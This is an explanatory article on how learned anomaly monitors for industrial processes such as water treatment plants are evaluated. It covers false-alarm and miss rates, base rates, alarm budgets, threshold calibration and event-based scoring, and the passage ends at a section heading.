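# How learned monitors in critical infrastructure control are evaluated: false alarms, missed detections and energy overhead

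## What does a learned monitor do, and what errors can it make?

A learned monitor is software that watches the measurements of an industrial process and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. Engineers train it on recordings of the plant, usually from ordinary days, instead of defining "abnormal" in advance, and it reports departures from those recordings. The departures can have very different causes, such as a stuck valve, a drifting sensor or a reading falsified by an attacker. Power grids, water works, chemical plants and nuclear plants all produce the long streams of sensor data that training requires.

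A monitor can raise an alarm while the plant runs normally (a false alarm) or raise none when something is wrong (a missed detection). The installer can almost always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a low count of false alarms means little without the count of missed detections.

### A water tank, its controls and its monitor

Industrial processes run on control loops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how these loops work in its 2023 guide to securing industrial control equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target (the set point) and computes a command, which an actuator such as a valve, pump or circuit breaker carries out. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others. Operators follow the process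 on a screen and can change the set points.

The first tank of the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), is a convenient example. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) describes its parts. Sensor LIT101 measures the water level, valve MV101 lets water in, and pump P101 sends water on to the second stage. A small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller, reads the level and controls the valve and the pump. It opens the valve when the level falls too low and closes it when the tank is full enough.

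Plants where an accident could injure people usually also have a separate protection system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit that engineers set beforehand. NIST notes that designers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controls so that a control failure does not disable it. A learned monitor is separate from both the ordinary controls and the protection system, and does not replace either.

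A learned monitor can catch an attack that a fixed limit misses. In one attack staged on SWaT, researchers froze the reported tank level at 700 mm and kept the pump running for 20 minutes to drain the tank. A low-level limit on that sensor would not trip, because the reported level never fell. But in normal operation the reading never stays perfectly still while water moves through the tank, and a forecasting network that Kravchik and Shabtai tested flagged the level sensor during this attack.

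The effect of an alarm depends on where engineers put the monitor. In the least intrusive arrangement, the alarm appears on the operator's screen and a person decides what to do. A false alarm then takes up the operator's attention, and a missed detection leaves the plant relying on its other defences. If a trained model sets the pump speed in place of a fixed rule, a monitor can warn when the plant drifts into conditions that were absent from that model's training data. An alarm can also automatically switch the plant to a simpler controller or start a shutdown. A false alarm then interrupts a healthy process, so the same error rate does much more harm. Kravchik and Shabtai evaluate only the alarms and do not specify who or what would respond to them.

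### From a reading to an alarm

Most learned monitors train only on normal data, which accumulates without extra work as the system runs. The alternative is to train on labelled examples of attacks and faults, which works well for the examples in the training set. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, report that a network trained this way detected more than 99.93% of known attacks on SWaT with no false alarms. It failed on attacks whose signatures were missing from its training data, and nobody can stage every possible combination of manipulated components.

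Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write the working of such a monitor as a short chain of formulas:

$$\hat{y}_t = F(X_t), \qquad r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad s_t = g(r_1, \dots, r_t), \qquad \text{alarm if } s_t > \tau$$

At time $t$, the trained model $F$ takes recent data $X_t$ and computes the expected sensor readings $\hat{y}_t$. The monitor subtracts these from the actual readings $y_t$ to get the residual $r_t$, which has one number per sensor. A scoring rule $g$ combines the residuals into a single anomaly score $s_t$, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

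Suppose the model expects a water level of 612 mm and the sensor reports 655 mm, which gives a residual of 43 mm. Whether that is large depends on the sensor, so Kravchik and Shabtai divide each residual by the largest one the same sensor produced on the training data. If the largest was 10 mm, the level sensor scores 4.3. They use the highest sensor score as the anomaly score and raise an alarm only if it stays above a threshold for a minimum time, which filters out brief glitches.

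Researchers set the threshold in several ways. Kravchik and Shabtai set a maximum number of false alarms on a held-out normal recording, then look for the smallest combination of threshold and waiting time that stays within that limit. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), on engine data, uses the mean of the normal scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation, such as 2.5. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), on monitors for water plants, uses the 99.5th percentile of the normal scores. Under this last rule, 0.5% of the normal windows in the calibration recording raise an alarm, but the rate may differ on later data.

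### Principal components, autoencoders and forecasts

The families of monitor differ mainly in how they compute the expected reading.

Principal component analysis (PCA) relies on sensors in a plant varying together. In the tank, inflow, outflow and level are related, so a few directions, each combining several sensors, account for most of the variation. The method finds those directions in normal data, projects each new set of readings onto them, and converts the result back into sensor values. The residual is the difference between the actual readings and these reconstructed values. According to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), process engineers had established this procedure by the early 1990s. They check whether the plant is at an unusual point along the familiar directions (score statistics) and how far it lies from them (squared prediction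 error).

An autoencoder does something similar but isn't limited to straight-line relations. It is a neural network trained to compress normal data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it, so it has to learn the regularities of that data. When new data lacks those regularities, the reconstruction is distorted. The monitor in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* compresses each window of ten time steps to 24 numbers, through a layer of 128 units, and then reconstructs it. For a plant with 51 channels, each window contains 510 numbers before compression.

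A forecasting network predicts the next readings from the previous ones. Kravchik and Shabtai use a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis. On hourly data from a simulated water network, their model worked best with the past 18 hours as input. Raman and colleagues describe a simpler version for SWaT, with one small network for each flow meter and each level sensor. They feed the networks' prediction errors into a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running total of deviations that can cross its limit even when no single deviation is large. On those components, this method detected about 99.91% of anomalies without a false alarm.

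*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) compares other designs, including generative models, which learn to produce realistic normal data, and one-class models, which learn a boundary around normal data. It also describes self-supervised models, which train on an artificial task, such as identifying which transformation was applied to a normal sample, and give less certain answers when a sample is abnormal. All of these designs compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so the same error counts apply to them.

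### The data on which researchers test

Four sources of data recur throughout the field. The oldest is the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable valves, which Downs and Vogel published in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993). It is still in use, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as having five main units and 52 variables, sampled every three minutes. The version that Hartung and colleagues used contains 20 types of fault, with 500 simulated runs of each.

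The other three are testbeds with real equipment. SWaT treats water in six stages, and SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 51 sensors and actuators, seven days of normal running and four days with 41 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai count 36 attacks in the same recording, and the difference affects scores calculated per attack. WADI is a water distribution network at the same university. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. HAI, from South Korea, combines physical equipment with simulation. In *HAI 1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to connect the control systems of a turbine, a boiler and a water treatment rig.

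### Counting right and wrong alarms

Each decision a monitor makes has one of four outcomes. If the sample is abnormal, an alarm is a true positive (TP) and no alarm is a false negative (FN), or miss. If the sample is normal, an alarm is a false positive (FP) and no alarm is a true negative (TN). All the common measures are ratios computed from the counts of these outcomes.

In an invented example, a monitor makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them about abnormal samples. The base rate, the share of samples that are abnormal, is therefore 2%. The table shows the monitor's results at three threshold settings.

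| Quantity | Formula | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 184 | 160 | 110 |
| False negatives | FN | 16 | 40 | 90 |
| False positives | FP | 490 | 98 | 10 |
| True negatives | TN | 9,310 | 9,702 | 9,790 |
| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 92% | 80% | 55% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 8% | 20% | 45% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
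| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 27% | 62% | 92% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 94.9% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 42% | 70% | 69% |

Raising the threshold from low to high removes 480 false positives and adds 74 misses. The model and its scores are the same in all three columns.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here because 98% of the samples are normal. It is highest at the setting that misses 45% of the abnormal samples. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 98.0% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the monitor at the low threshold.

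Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it is probably the measure operators notice most directly. At the low threshold, almost three in four alarms are false even though the false positive rate is only 5%. The two measures are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Raman and colleagues report "false alarms" of 34.87% to 64.21% for four classical detectors on SWaT, but these figures are shares of the alarms raised and do not directly measure how often a normal sample sets off an alarm.

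Precision also depends on the base rate, which is a property of the plant or the test set, not the monitor. If only 10 of the 10,000 samples are abnormal, a monitor at the middle threshold, with its miss rate of 20% and false positive rate of 1%, produces 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Precision drops from 62% to 7%, and F1 from 70% to 14%. The test recordings that Shi and colleagues used have base rates of about 12% for SWaT, 6% to 7% for WADI and 2% to 4% for HAI, so precision figures from different testbeds are hard to compare.

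F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. Its weakness is that very different monitors can have nearly the same F1, as the middle and high thresholds do. On SWaT, Kravchik and Shabtai report an F1 of 0.871 for a forecasting network from their earlier work and 0.879 for PCA over short time windows. The network has a precision of 0.968 and misses 21% of attack samples, while PCA has a precision of 0.92 and misses 16%. At SWaT's base rate, the false positive rates are roughly 0.4% and 1.0%. Although the F1 values are close, this difference is large for a plant that has to send someone to check every alarm.

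The same two papers also show that ranking families of monitor by name can be misleading. Raman and colleagues found that 64% of the alarms from their PCA detector on SWaT were false, compared with 8% to 12% for Kravchik and Shabtai's versions of PCA. Kravchik and Shabtai had first removed channels whose readings shifted between the training and test recordings, which would otherwise have caused many false alarms. Data preparation may well explain more of the gap than any difference in method.

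Which threshold is best depends on what each error costs. Hartung and colleagues observe that a miss generally costs more than a false alarm, but that the actual costs differ from case to case. In the table, moving from the high threshold to the middle one buys 50 fewer misses for 88 more false positives, so it pays if a miss costs more than about 1.8 false alarms. Moving on to the low threshold buys only 24 fewer misses for 392 more false positives, and pays only if a miss costs more than about 16. (This treats every sample as a separate case. An attack that lasts an hour covers many samples, and catching one of them may be enough.)

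To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Joining the three settings in the table and the two end points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.95.

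Of the 0.95 area under the ROC curve, 0.91 comes from the part where the false positive rate is above 5%. Few control rooms would accept a monitor that raises an alarm on more than one normal decision in twenty. Blakely makes the same objection to the area under the precision–recall curve, another common summary, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would select. He instead sets an alarm budget, a maximum false positive rate, before testing and measures the detection rate at that limit.

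Even a monitor that separates normal from abnormal samples well can miss its intended false positive rate. Shi and colleagues applied two scoring rules to the residuals of one forecasting network on the HAI dataset. The newer rule, which took account of how the residuals normally vary together, raised the ROC-AUC from 0.842 to 0.890. They then set each rule's threshold at the 99.5th percentile of its scores on normal development data, which should give a false positive rate of 0.5%. The older rule had a false positive rate of 0.51% and detected 38.4% of attack samples, while the newer one detected 72.1% but had a false positive rate of 2.19%. With 39,236 normal and 935 attack samples, the newer rule produced roughly 860 false positives and had a precision of 44%, compared with roughly 200 and 64% for the older rule.

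The newer rule ranks the samples better. When both rules have a false positive rate of 1%, the newer one detects 67.1% of attack samples and the older one detects 43.3%. But finding the threshold that gives exactly 1% required the labels of the test recording, and an operator setting a threshold for next month's data has no labels for that data.

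## How many false alarms can a control room bear?

Even a false positive rate of 1% can produce many false alarms, because a monitor makes so many decisions. One that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so on a healthy plant a rate of 1% produces about 29 false alarms a day and a rate of 0.1% produces about 3. If the monitor decides every six seconds, the same rates produce about 144 and 14.

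### Rare events and the base rate

Suppose a plant has one real disturbance in a year and it lasts an hour. At one decision every 30 seconds, the year contains 1,051,200 samples, of which 120 are abnormal. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% flags 108 of those. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,051 normal samples, so its precision is 9%. If its false positive rate is 1%, it flags about 10,511 normal samples, and its precision drops to 1%. Accuracy is again uninformative, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.

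The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, precision depends mostly on $f$. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 9% to 10%, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% instead increases it to about 51%.

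The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector alone and ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999) brought this idea into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than the detection rate does, and he doubted that any detector of the time could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

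He acknowledged that his argument's weak point was the base rate, which he had guessed. The plant's rate of one bad hour a year is also a guess. If a plant instead has a one-hour fault every week, the base rate rises to about 0.6%, and the same monitor has a precision of 84% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 35% at 1%. The argument therefore applies most strongly to monitors meant for rare events such as attacks, and much less to those meant for everyday faults.

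Monitors also look more precise on public test sets than they would in a plant, because anomalies make up a larger share of the data. On the SWaT test recording, where the base rate is about 12%, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 92%, compared with 1% over the plant's year. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) note in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* that anomaly rates in mass manufacturing easily fall below 1% and that benchmark datasets usually have higher ones. One production-line dataset in their survey has 1.18 million examples, of which 0.6% are faulty.

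Low precision may be acceptable when a missed disturbance could destroy a reactor, because a thousand wasted checks a year would do far less harm. This holds only if the operator checks the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson believed that after a run of false alarms, the security officer would learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate each one. He offered this as an opinion, and the evidence for it comes mostly from industrial control rooms.

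### What the guidance allows and what operators do

Process plants have had too many alarms since long before machine learning, because adding an alarm to a computerised control system takes only a few keystrokes. The best-known guide to the problem is *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191 after its publisher, EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Its third edition was already aligned with two standards, ISA-18.2 in the United States and the international IEC 62682. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the British version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice, according to its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

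The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the targets from all three documents. In steady operation, an operator's console should show about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. About two in ten minutes is "sub-optimal" and more than two is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, act, and see the reading recover before taking on the next alarm. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and a console should spend less than 1% of its time in one. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives the maximum manageable long-term average as 12 an hour, or 288 a day. It also attributes the targets largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they should be read as sensible rules of thumb rather than measured limits of human attention.

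One learned monitor that raises three false alarms a day uses up 2% of the target load, and one that raises 29 uses up 20%. The target covers every alarm on the console, though, and a plant may have many monitors. Twenty of them, each with a false positive rate of 1% and a decision every 30 seconds, would produce 576 false alarms a day, four times the target.

If each false alarm takes an operator the full ten minutes, 29 a day take up nearly five hours, or 20% of the operator time at one console staffed around the clock. One company quoted in exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi-Operator Control Room* wanted operators to spend no more than 10% of their time on all alarms in its "good" scenario.

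The guidance also covers whether operators can act on each alarm, which an alarm count doesn't measure. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be useful and relevant and have a defined response. For waterworks, Nasby's *How to apply ISA-18.2 Alarm Management Techniques to SCADA Systems* (2015) recommends a master list that gives the consequence of ignoring each alarm, the expected response and the time available. For a low-oxygen alarm in an aeration tank, for example, the listed response is to investigate and turn on more blowers within an hour. A high anomaly score has no such entry, so unless the monitor also points to a sensor or a likely cause, the operator has to work out what to do from scratch. Dismissing a false alarm then probably takes longer than responding to a true one from a level switch.

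In 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed five hours later. The official report, quoted in Yokogawa's *Too Much Information*, found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.3 seconds. At times that morning they did nothing except acknowledge alarms. However, this was a real emergency, and the alarms weren't necessarily false.

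The Australian gas plant explosion of September 1998, which killed two people, is closer to the problem of a monitor that often raises false alarms on ordinary days. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. The system once raised 8,500, in a single 12-hour shift according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The ordinary rate was only slightly above the 288 a day considered manageable under the standards.

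Accidents are a biased sample, since investigators seldom count alarms at plants where nothing went wrong. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) avoids this bias by using more than 2,000 days of records from 11 working ships, which it compares with the same industrial standards. One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, though its engineering officers guessed 22. During one departure, the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in that time, and the other 64 went unnoticed or stayed suppressed after an earlier silencing. This is direct evidence of people disregarding most alarms, although an engine room differs from a chemical plant.

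| Source of alarms | Alarms a day |
|---|---|
| One monitor, 0.1% false positive rate, a decision every 30 seconds | 3 |
| One monitor, 1% false positive rate, a decision every 30 seconds | 29 |
| Target for one console | 144 |
| Maximum manageable for one console | 288 |
| Australian gas plant, routine | 300–400 |
| Large cruise ship, average | 2,520 |

Control rooms also usually have alarms to handle before a learned monitor adds any. UNITRACC's *Harnessing Data to Meet Alarm System Standard* (2022), written by an executive of a telemetry supplier, reports 40,000 to 60,000 alarms a quarter at UK water utilities. If that figure is per utility, it amounts to 440 to 660 alarms a day.

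All of these counts come from conventional alarms, most of which sound when one reading crosses a limit. Companies that run learned monitors in daily service appear to have published hardly any counts. The claim that operators will stop trusting such a monitor at a particular false alarm rate is therefore an extrapolation, though a well-founded one. The existing evidence suggests that operators lose trust in a monitor before they run out of time to check its alarms. They can easily check three false alarms a day, but over the year in the example they would see about a thousand false alarms and one real event.

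One way to reduce the burden on operators is to keep the monitor's output off the alarm screen. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response, and Nasby advises plants to show maintenance alerts and other non-urgent messages elsewhere. An engineer who reviews the previous day's flagged periods each morning can tolerate lower precision than an operator interrupted by a horn at night. The delay is acceptable for a slowly fouling pump but not for an attack that drains a tank in 20 minutes.

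### Alarm budgets and areas under curves

A site that knows how many false alarms it will accept can divide that number by the number of decisions the monitor makes in the same period. The result is a false positive rate, which becomes the site's alarm budget. At 2,880 decisions a day, three false alarms a day gives a rate of about 0.1%, and one a week gives about 0.005%. Blakely, who compared monitors on a simulator and a real facility, used 0.1% but left each site to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

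A false-alarm budget caps the share of scores that raise false alarms, so at the same rate, a monitor that produces scores more often will interrupt operators more often. In Blakely's tests, a monitor that scored every sample produced about 20 scores for each one from a forecasting network. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the network would raise about one false alarm a week and the other monitor about 20.

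An ROC curve is a staircase, because the false positive rate jumps each time the falling threshold passes the score of another normal sample. Plotting software often joins the corners with sloping lines, but no threshold achieves the performance shown along those lines. Blakely therefore reads the detection rate at a given false-alarm budget from the last corner within that budget. He left one detector out of this comparison because it gave only about 11 distinct scores to some 11,500 normal samples, which left hardly any usable corner at a tight budget.

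The area under the ROC curve can rank monitors in the wrong order for a given limit on false alarms. In an invented example, monitor A scores 60% of abnormal samples above every normal one and scores the other 40% no differently from normal data, so its area is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Monitor B scores every abnormal sample above 95% of the normal ones but below the remaining 5%, so its area is 0.95. If at most 1% of normal samples may raise an alarm, monitor A detects about 60% of abnormal samples and monitor B detects none.

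Monitors like B occur in practice. Blakely reports an area of 0.965 for an autoencoder on a disturbance that pushes sensors outside their usual range. At the second of his four severity levels and a 0.1% budget, his two neural monitors each flagged at most about 10% of that disturbance's samples. The area is still useful in development, where it shows whether the scores separate the classes at all.

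### Working out a rate from accuracy, precision and recall

Many papers report accuracy, precision and recall but no false positive rate, which can be calculated from the other three. For example, *Securing Time Integrity in Energy IoT Against Clock Drift and Y2K38 Failures* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) reports headline results of 95.7% accuracy, 94.0% precision and 92.0% recall for STGAT, a neural network built to detect corrupted clocks in networked energy devices.

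Let $\pi$ be the unknown share of abnormal data, and write each outcome as a share of all decisions. A recall of 92% means that true positives are $0.92\pi$ and misses are $0.08\pi$. A precision of 94% means 6 false positives for every 94 true ones. Accuracy of 95.7% means that both kinds of error add up to 4.3%:

$$FP = \frac{0.06}{0.94} \times 0.92\pi \approx 0.0587\pi, \qquad 0.08\pi + 0.0587\pi = 0.043 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \approx 0.31$$

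$$f = \frac{FP}{1-\pi} \approx \frac{0.0182}{0.69} \approx 2.6\%$$

About 31% of the test data was abnormal, and the monitor flagged about 2.6% of the normal data. When Jamshidi and colleagues measured energy use in trials on a small gateway computer, the monitor processed 300 windows of data each half hour, or one every six seconds. At that rate it would process 14,400 windows a day, and flagging 2.6% of them would produce about 380 false alarms, more than the maximum manageable load for a whole console. With the same detection and false positive rates but only one abnormal hour a year, precision would fall from 94% to 0.4%.

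This calculation isn't in the paper. It assumes that precision and recall refer to the abnormal class, applies a rate from an offline test to the pace of the gateway trials, and counts every flagged window as a separate alarm. Neighbouring windows overlap, so false alarms probably come in runs and an operator would see fewer than 380. The published figures also may not all mean the same thing. The same algebra applied to a plain recurrent network in the same comparison (90.2% accuracy, 91% precision, 90% recall) gives a base rate of 52%, but a single test set can have only one base rate. Some of the figures may therefore be averages over classes or repeated runs. Without a published false positive rate, 2.6% is best treated as a rough estimate.

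A monitor with high accuracy can still raise many false alarms. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (Hossan, Rubel and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.1% accuracy and a false positive rate of about 2% on recorded computer-network traffic. At one decision every 30 seconds, a 2% rate would mean about 58 false alarms a day, and network monitors usually make decisions far more often.

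### Setting a threshold for a chosen rate

Once a site has chosen a rate, someone has to find the threshold that produces it, and the only material available is normal data.

A threshold at the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations gives a known false-alarm rate only if the scores follow a known distribution. If they follow a bell curve, 0.6% of normal samples exceed the threshold, which is 18 false alarms in a day of 2,880 decisions. Anomaly scores often have a long upper tail. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the best guarantee (Cantelli's inequality) is that at most $1/(1+2.5^2)$, or about 14%, of normal samples exceed the threshold, which allows almost 400 false alarms a day.

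Setting the alarm threshold at a percentile of the scores from normal operation avoids assuming that those scores follow a bell curve. Conformal calibration does this with a small correction to the percentile, which guarantees a limit on the expected false alarm rate.

1. Train the monitor, then set aside $n$ normal samples that played no part in training.
2. Compute their anomaly scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
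3. For a target rate $\alpha$, compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds it.

If a new normal sample comes from the same source as the calibration samples, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The monitor raises an alarm only if the score is in the top $n+1-k$ places, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works or how its scores are distributed.

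Because of the rounding, $k$ is larger than $n$ whenever $(n+1)\alpha$ is less than 1. There is then no $k$th score, and the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that never triggers an alarm. A false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 calibration samples, which take a little over eight hours to collect at one every 30 seconds. A rate of one false alarm a week requires about a week of clean data, and a rate of one a year requires about a year.

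Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the plant might have produced. With the minimum of 999 independent samples, the threshold is the highest score among them, and there is a 13.5% chance that the true false positive rate is more than double the target. With about 100,000 samples, or five weeks, the true rate lies between roughly 0.08% and 0.12% in 95% of cases. Successive readings from a plant resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent samples, and the real uncertainty is larger.

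Conformal calibration's most important assumption is that new normal data resemble the calibration data. Eight hours of readings from a quiet night don't represent a busy afternoon. In Shi and colleagues' test on HAI, where this resemblance failed, a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 0.5% gave 2.19%. Conformal calibration would have missed the target by about as much, because its correction is negligible for large samples and it would have chosen almost the same threshold from the same data. It removes the error from guessing the shape of the score distribution, but not the error from changes in the plant. Its guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that assigned random scores would meet it and detect nothing useful.

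### Grouping and persistence

Further logic usually sits between the threshold and the operator, and it can change the number of alarms more than the threshold does. Control engineers have used such logic on ordinary alarms for decades. Nasby describes an on-delay, which works like the minimum waiting time that Kravchik and Shabtai use. In his example, a high level in a pumping pit has to last 60 seconds before it raises an alarm, because the pump normally switches on and clears it sooner. He also describes a deadband, which stops an alarm from flickering when a reading hovers around its limit. For example, an alarm that starts above 8.0 metres ends only below 7.9. A learned monitor can apply a deadband to its anomaly score in the same way.

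The benefit depends on whether false alarms come singly or in runs. The table shows results for a monitor that makes 2,880 decisions a day with a false positive rate of 1%. In the first column of results, false positives are independent of each other. In the second, half of all false positives are followed immediately by another.

| What counts as an alarm | Independent false positives | Half followed by another |
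|---|---|---|
| Every flagged sample | 28.8 a day | 28.8 a day |
| Each unbroken run of flagged samples | 28.5 a day | 14.4 a day |
| Each run of at least two | 0.29 a day | 7.2 a day |
| Each run of at least three | 0.003 a day | 3.6 a day |

Waiting for three flagged samples in a row would reduce 29 false alarms a day to about one a year if errors were independent, but only to between three and four a day if they were clustered. Plant data are much closer to the clustered case, because the causes of false positives, such as a change of load or a sensor that needs cleaning, last longer than 30 seconds. Cubing 1% to predict the false alarm rate therefore gives a figure that is far too low.

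Grouping flagged samples without a delay reduces the number of alarms but does not make them more trustworthy. The 108 flagged samples from the year's one real disturbance become a handful of alarms, or perhaps a single one. The false positives fall only by half in the clustered case, to more than 5,000 runs a year. Precision per alarm is therefore even lower than the 1% calculated from samples.

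Persistence rules remove some false alarms but delay real ones. Requiring three consecutive flagged samples at 30-second intervals postpones the alarm by at least a minute, and a monitor that flags a weak disturbance intermittently may never produce three in a row. Summing the evidence over a sliding window, as Jamshidi and colleagues do, is less affected by gaps. They also raise the threshold when the summed score has recently been volatile, which should suppress some false alarms, although a real fault can make the score volatile too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a similar compromise in computer security, in which the response depends on a waiting time, because acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring signals makes the detector pointless.

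These rules change the rates of both false alarms and missed detections, so a false positive rate measured on raw samples doesn't describe the alarms that reach the operator. A test meant to inform a control room has to apply the delay, grouping and deadband that the plant will use, then count the alarms per day that remain.

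## When does an event count as missed?

Faults and attacks last for minutes or hours, so each one covers many samples. A monitor may flag all of them, a few or only the last, and its miss rate depends on which of these counts as a detection. Researchers use more than twenty metrics to decide this, and different metrics can give the same alarms very different scores.

### Three events under six counting rules

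In an invented example, a monitor makes one decision a minute for a day, or 1,440 decisions. Three events take place:

- A sensor drifts for 120 minutes from 02:00. The monitor starts flagging it after 8 minutes and continues for 80.
- An attacker drains a tank for 20 minutes from 10:00. The monitor flags only the last 2 minutes.
- A valve sticks for 10 minutes from 18:00. The monitor flags nothing.

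The monitor also raises false alarms at 06:00, 14:00 and 21:00, which last 5, 1 and 4 minutes.

| Counting rule | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Per sample | 45% | 89% |
| Per sample, with point adjustment | 7% | 93% |
| Per event, any overlap | 33% | 40% |
| Range-based, share of each event flagged | 74% | 40% |
| Range-based, half the credit for any overlap | 54% | 40% |
| Per event, alarm within 10 minutes | 67% | 25% |

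The monitor flagged 82 of the 150 abnormal samples and 10 normal ones. Its per-sample precision of 89% is misleadingly high because the one long alarm on the drifting sensor counts 80 times. An operator would have seen five alarms that day, three of them false.

Per-event scoring is closer to the operator's view. In *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues count an event as detected if any alarm overlaps it, and each run of flagged samples that overlaps no event as one false alarm. The monitor detects two of the three events and raises three false alarms, so its precision is 2 / (2 + 3).

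Range-based scoring gives each event a mark between 0 and 1. Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues (2022), in *Volume Under the Surface*, set out the formula, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\alpha E_i + (1-\alpha)\, O_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of events, $E_i$ is 1 if any alarm overlaps event $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $O_i$ is the share of the event that the monitor flagged. With $\alpha = 0$, the usual default, only the share counts, and the three events score 0.67, 0.10 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they score 0.83, 0.55 and 0. The evaluator can also give more weight to the early part of an event, or divide the credit when the alarm comes in fragments, so two papers that both report "range-based F1" may use different settings.

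Long events dominate any metric that counts samples. The drifting sensor accounts for 80% of the day's abnormal samples, so a monitor that flagged all of it and ignored the other two events would miss only 20% of the abnormal samples. In *OIPR*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this effect on the SWaT water treatment recording with an artificial detector that flags every sample of the longest events and nothing else. It caught 65.7% of the abnormal samples but only 2.9% of the events, which is one attack out of about 35. They also ran Autoformer, a neural network, which caught 65.6% of the samples and, under two of their three event-based metrics, the same 2.9% of events. Its per-sample F1 was a respectable 0.792, but it almost certainly found one very long attack and practically nothing else.

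Range-based precision can also mislead, because it counts each separate alarm. Suppose the alarm on the drifting sensor flickers and breaks into eight pieces. This is worse for the operator, yet precision rises from 40% (two of five alarms correct) to 75% (nine of twelve). The per-event formula avoids this by counting each detected event once, however many pieces the alarm breaks into.

### Point adjustment and random alarms

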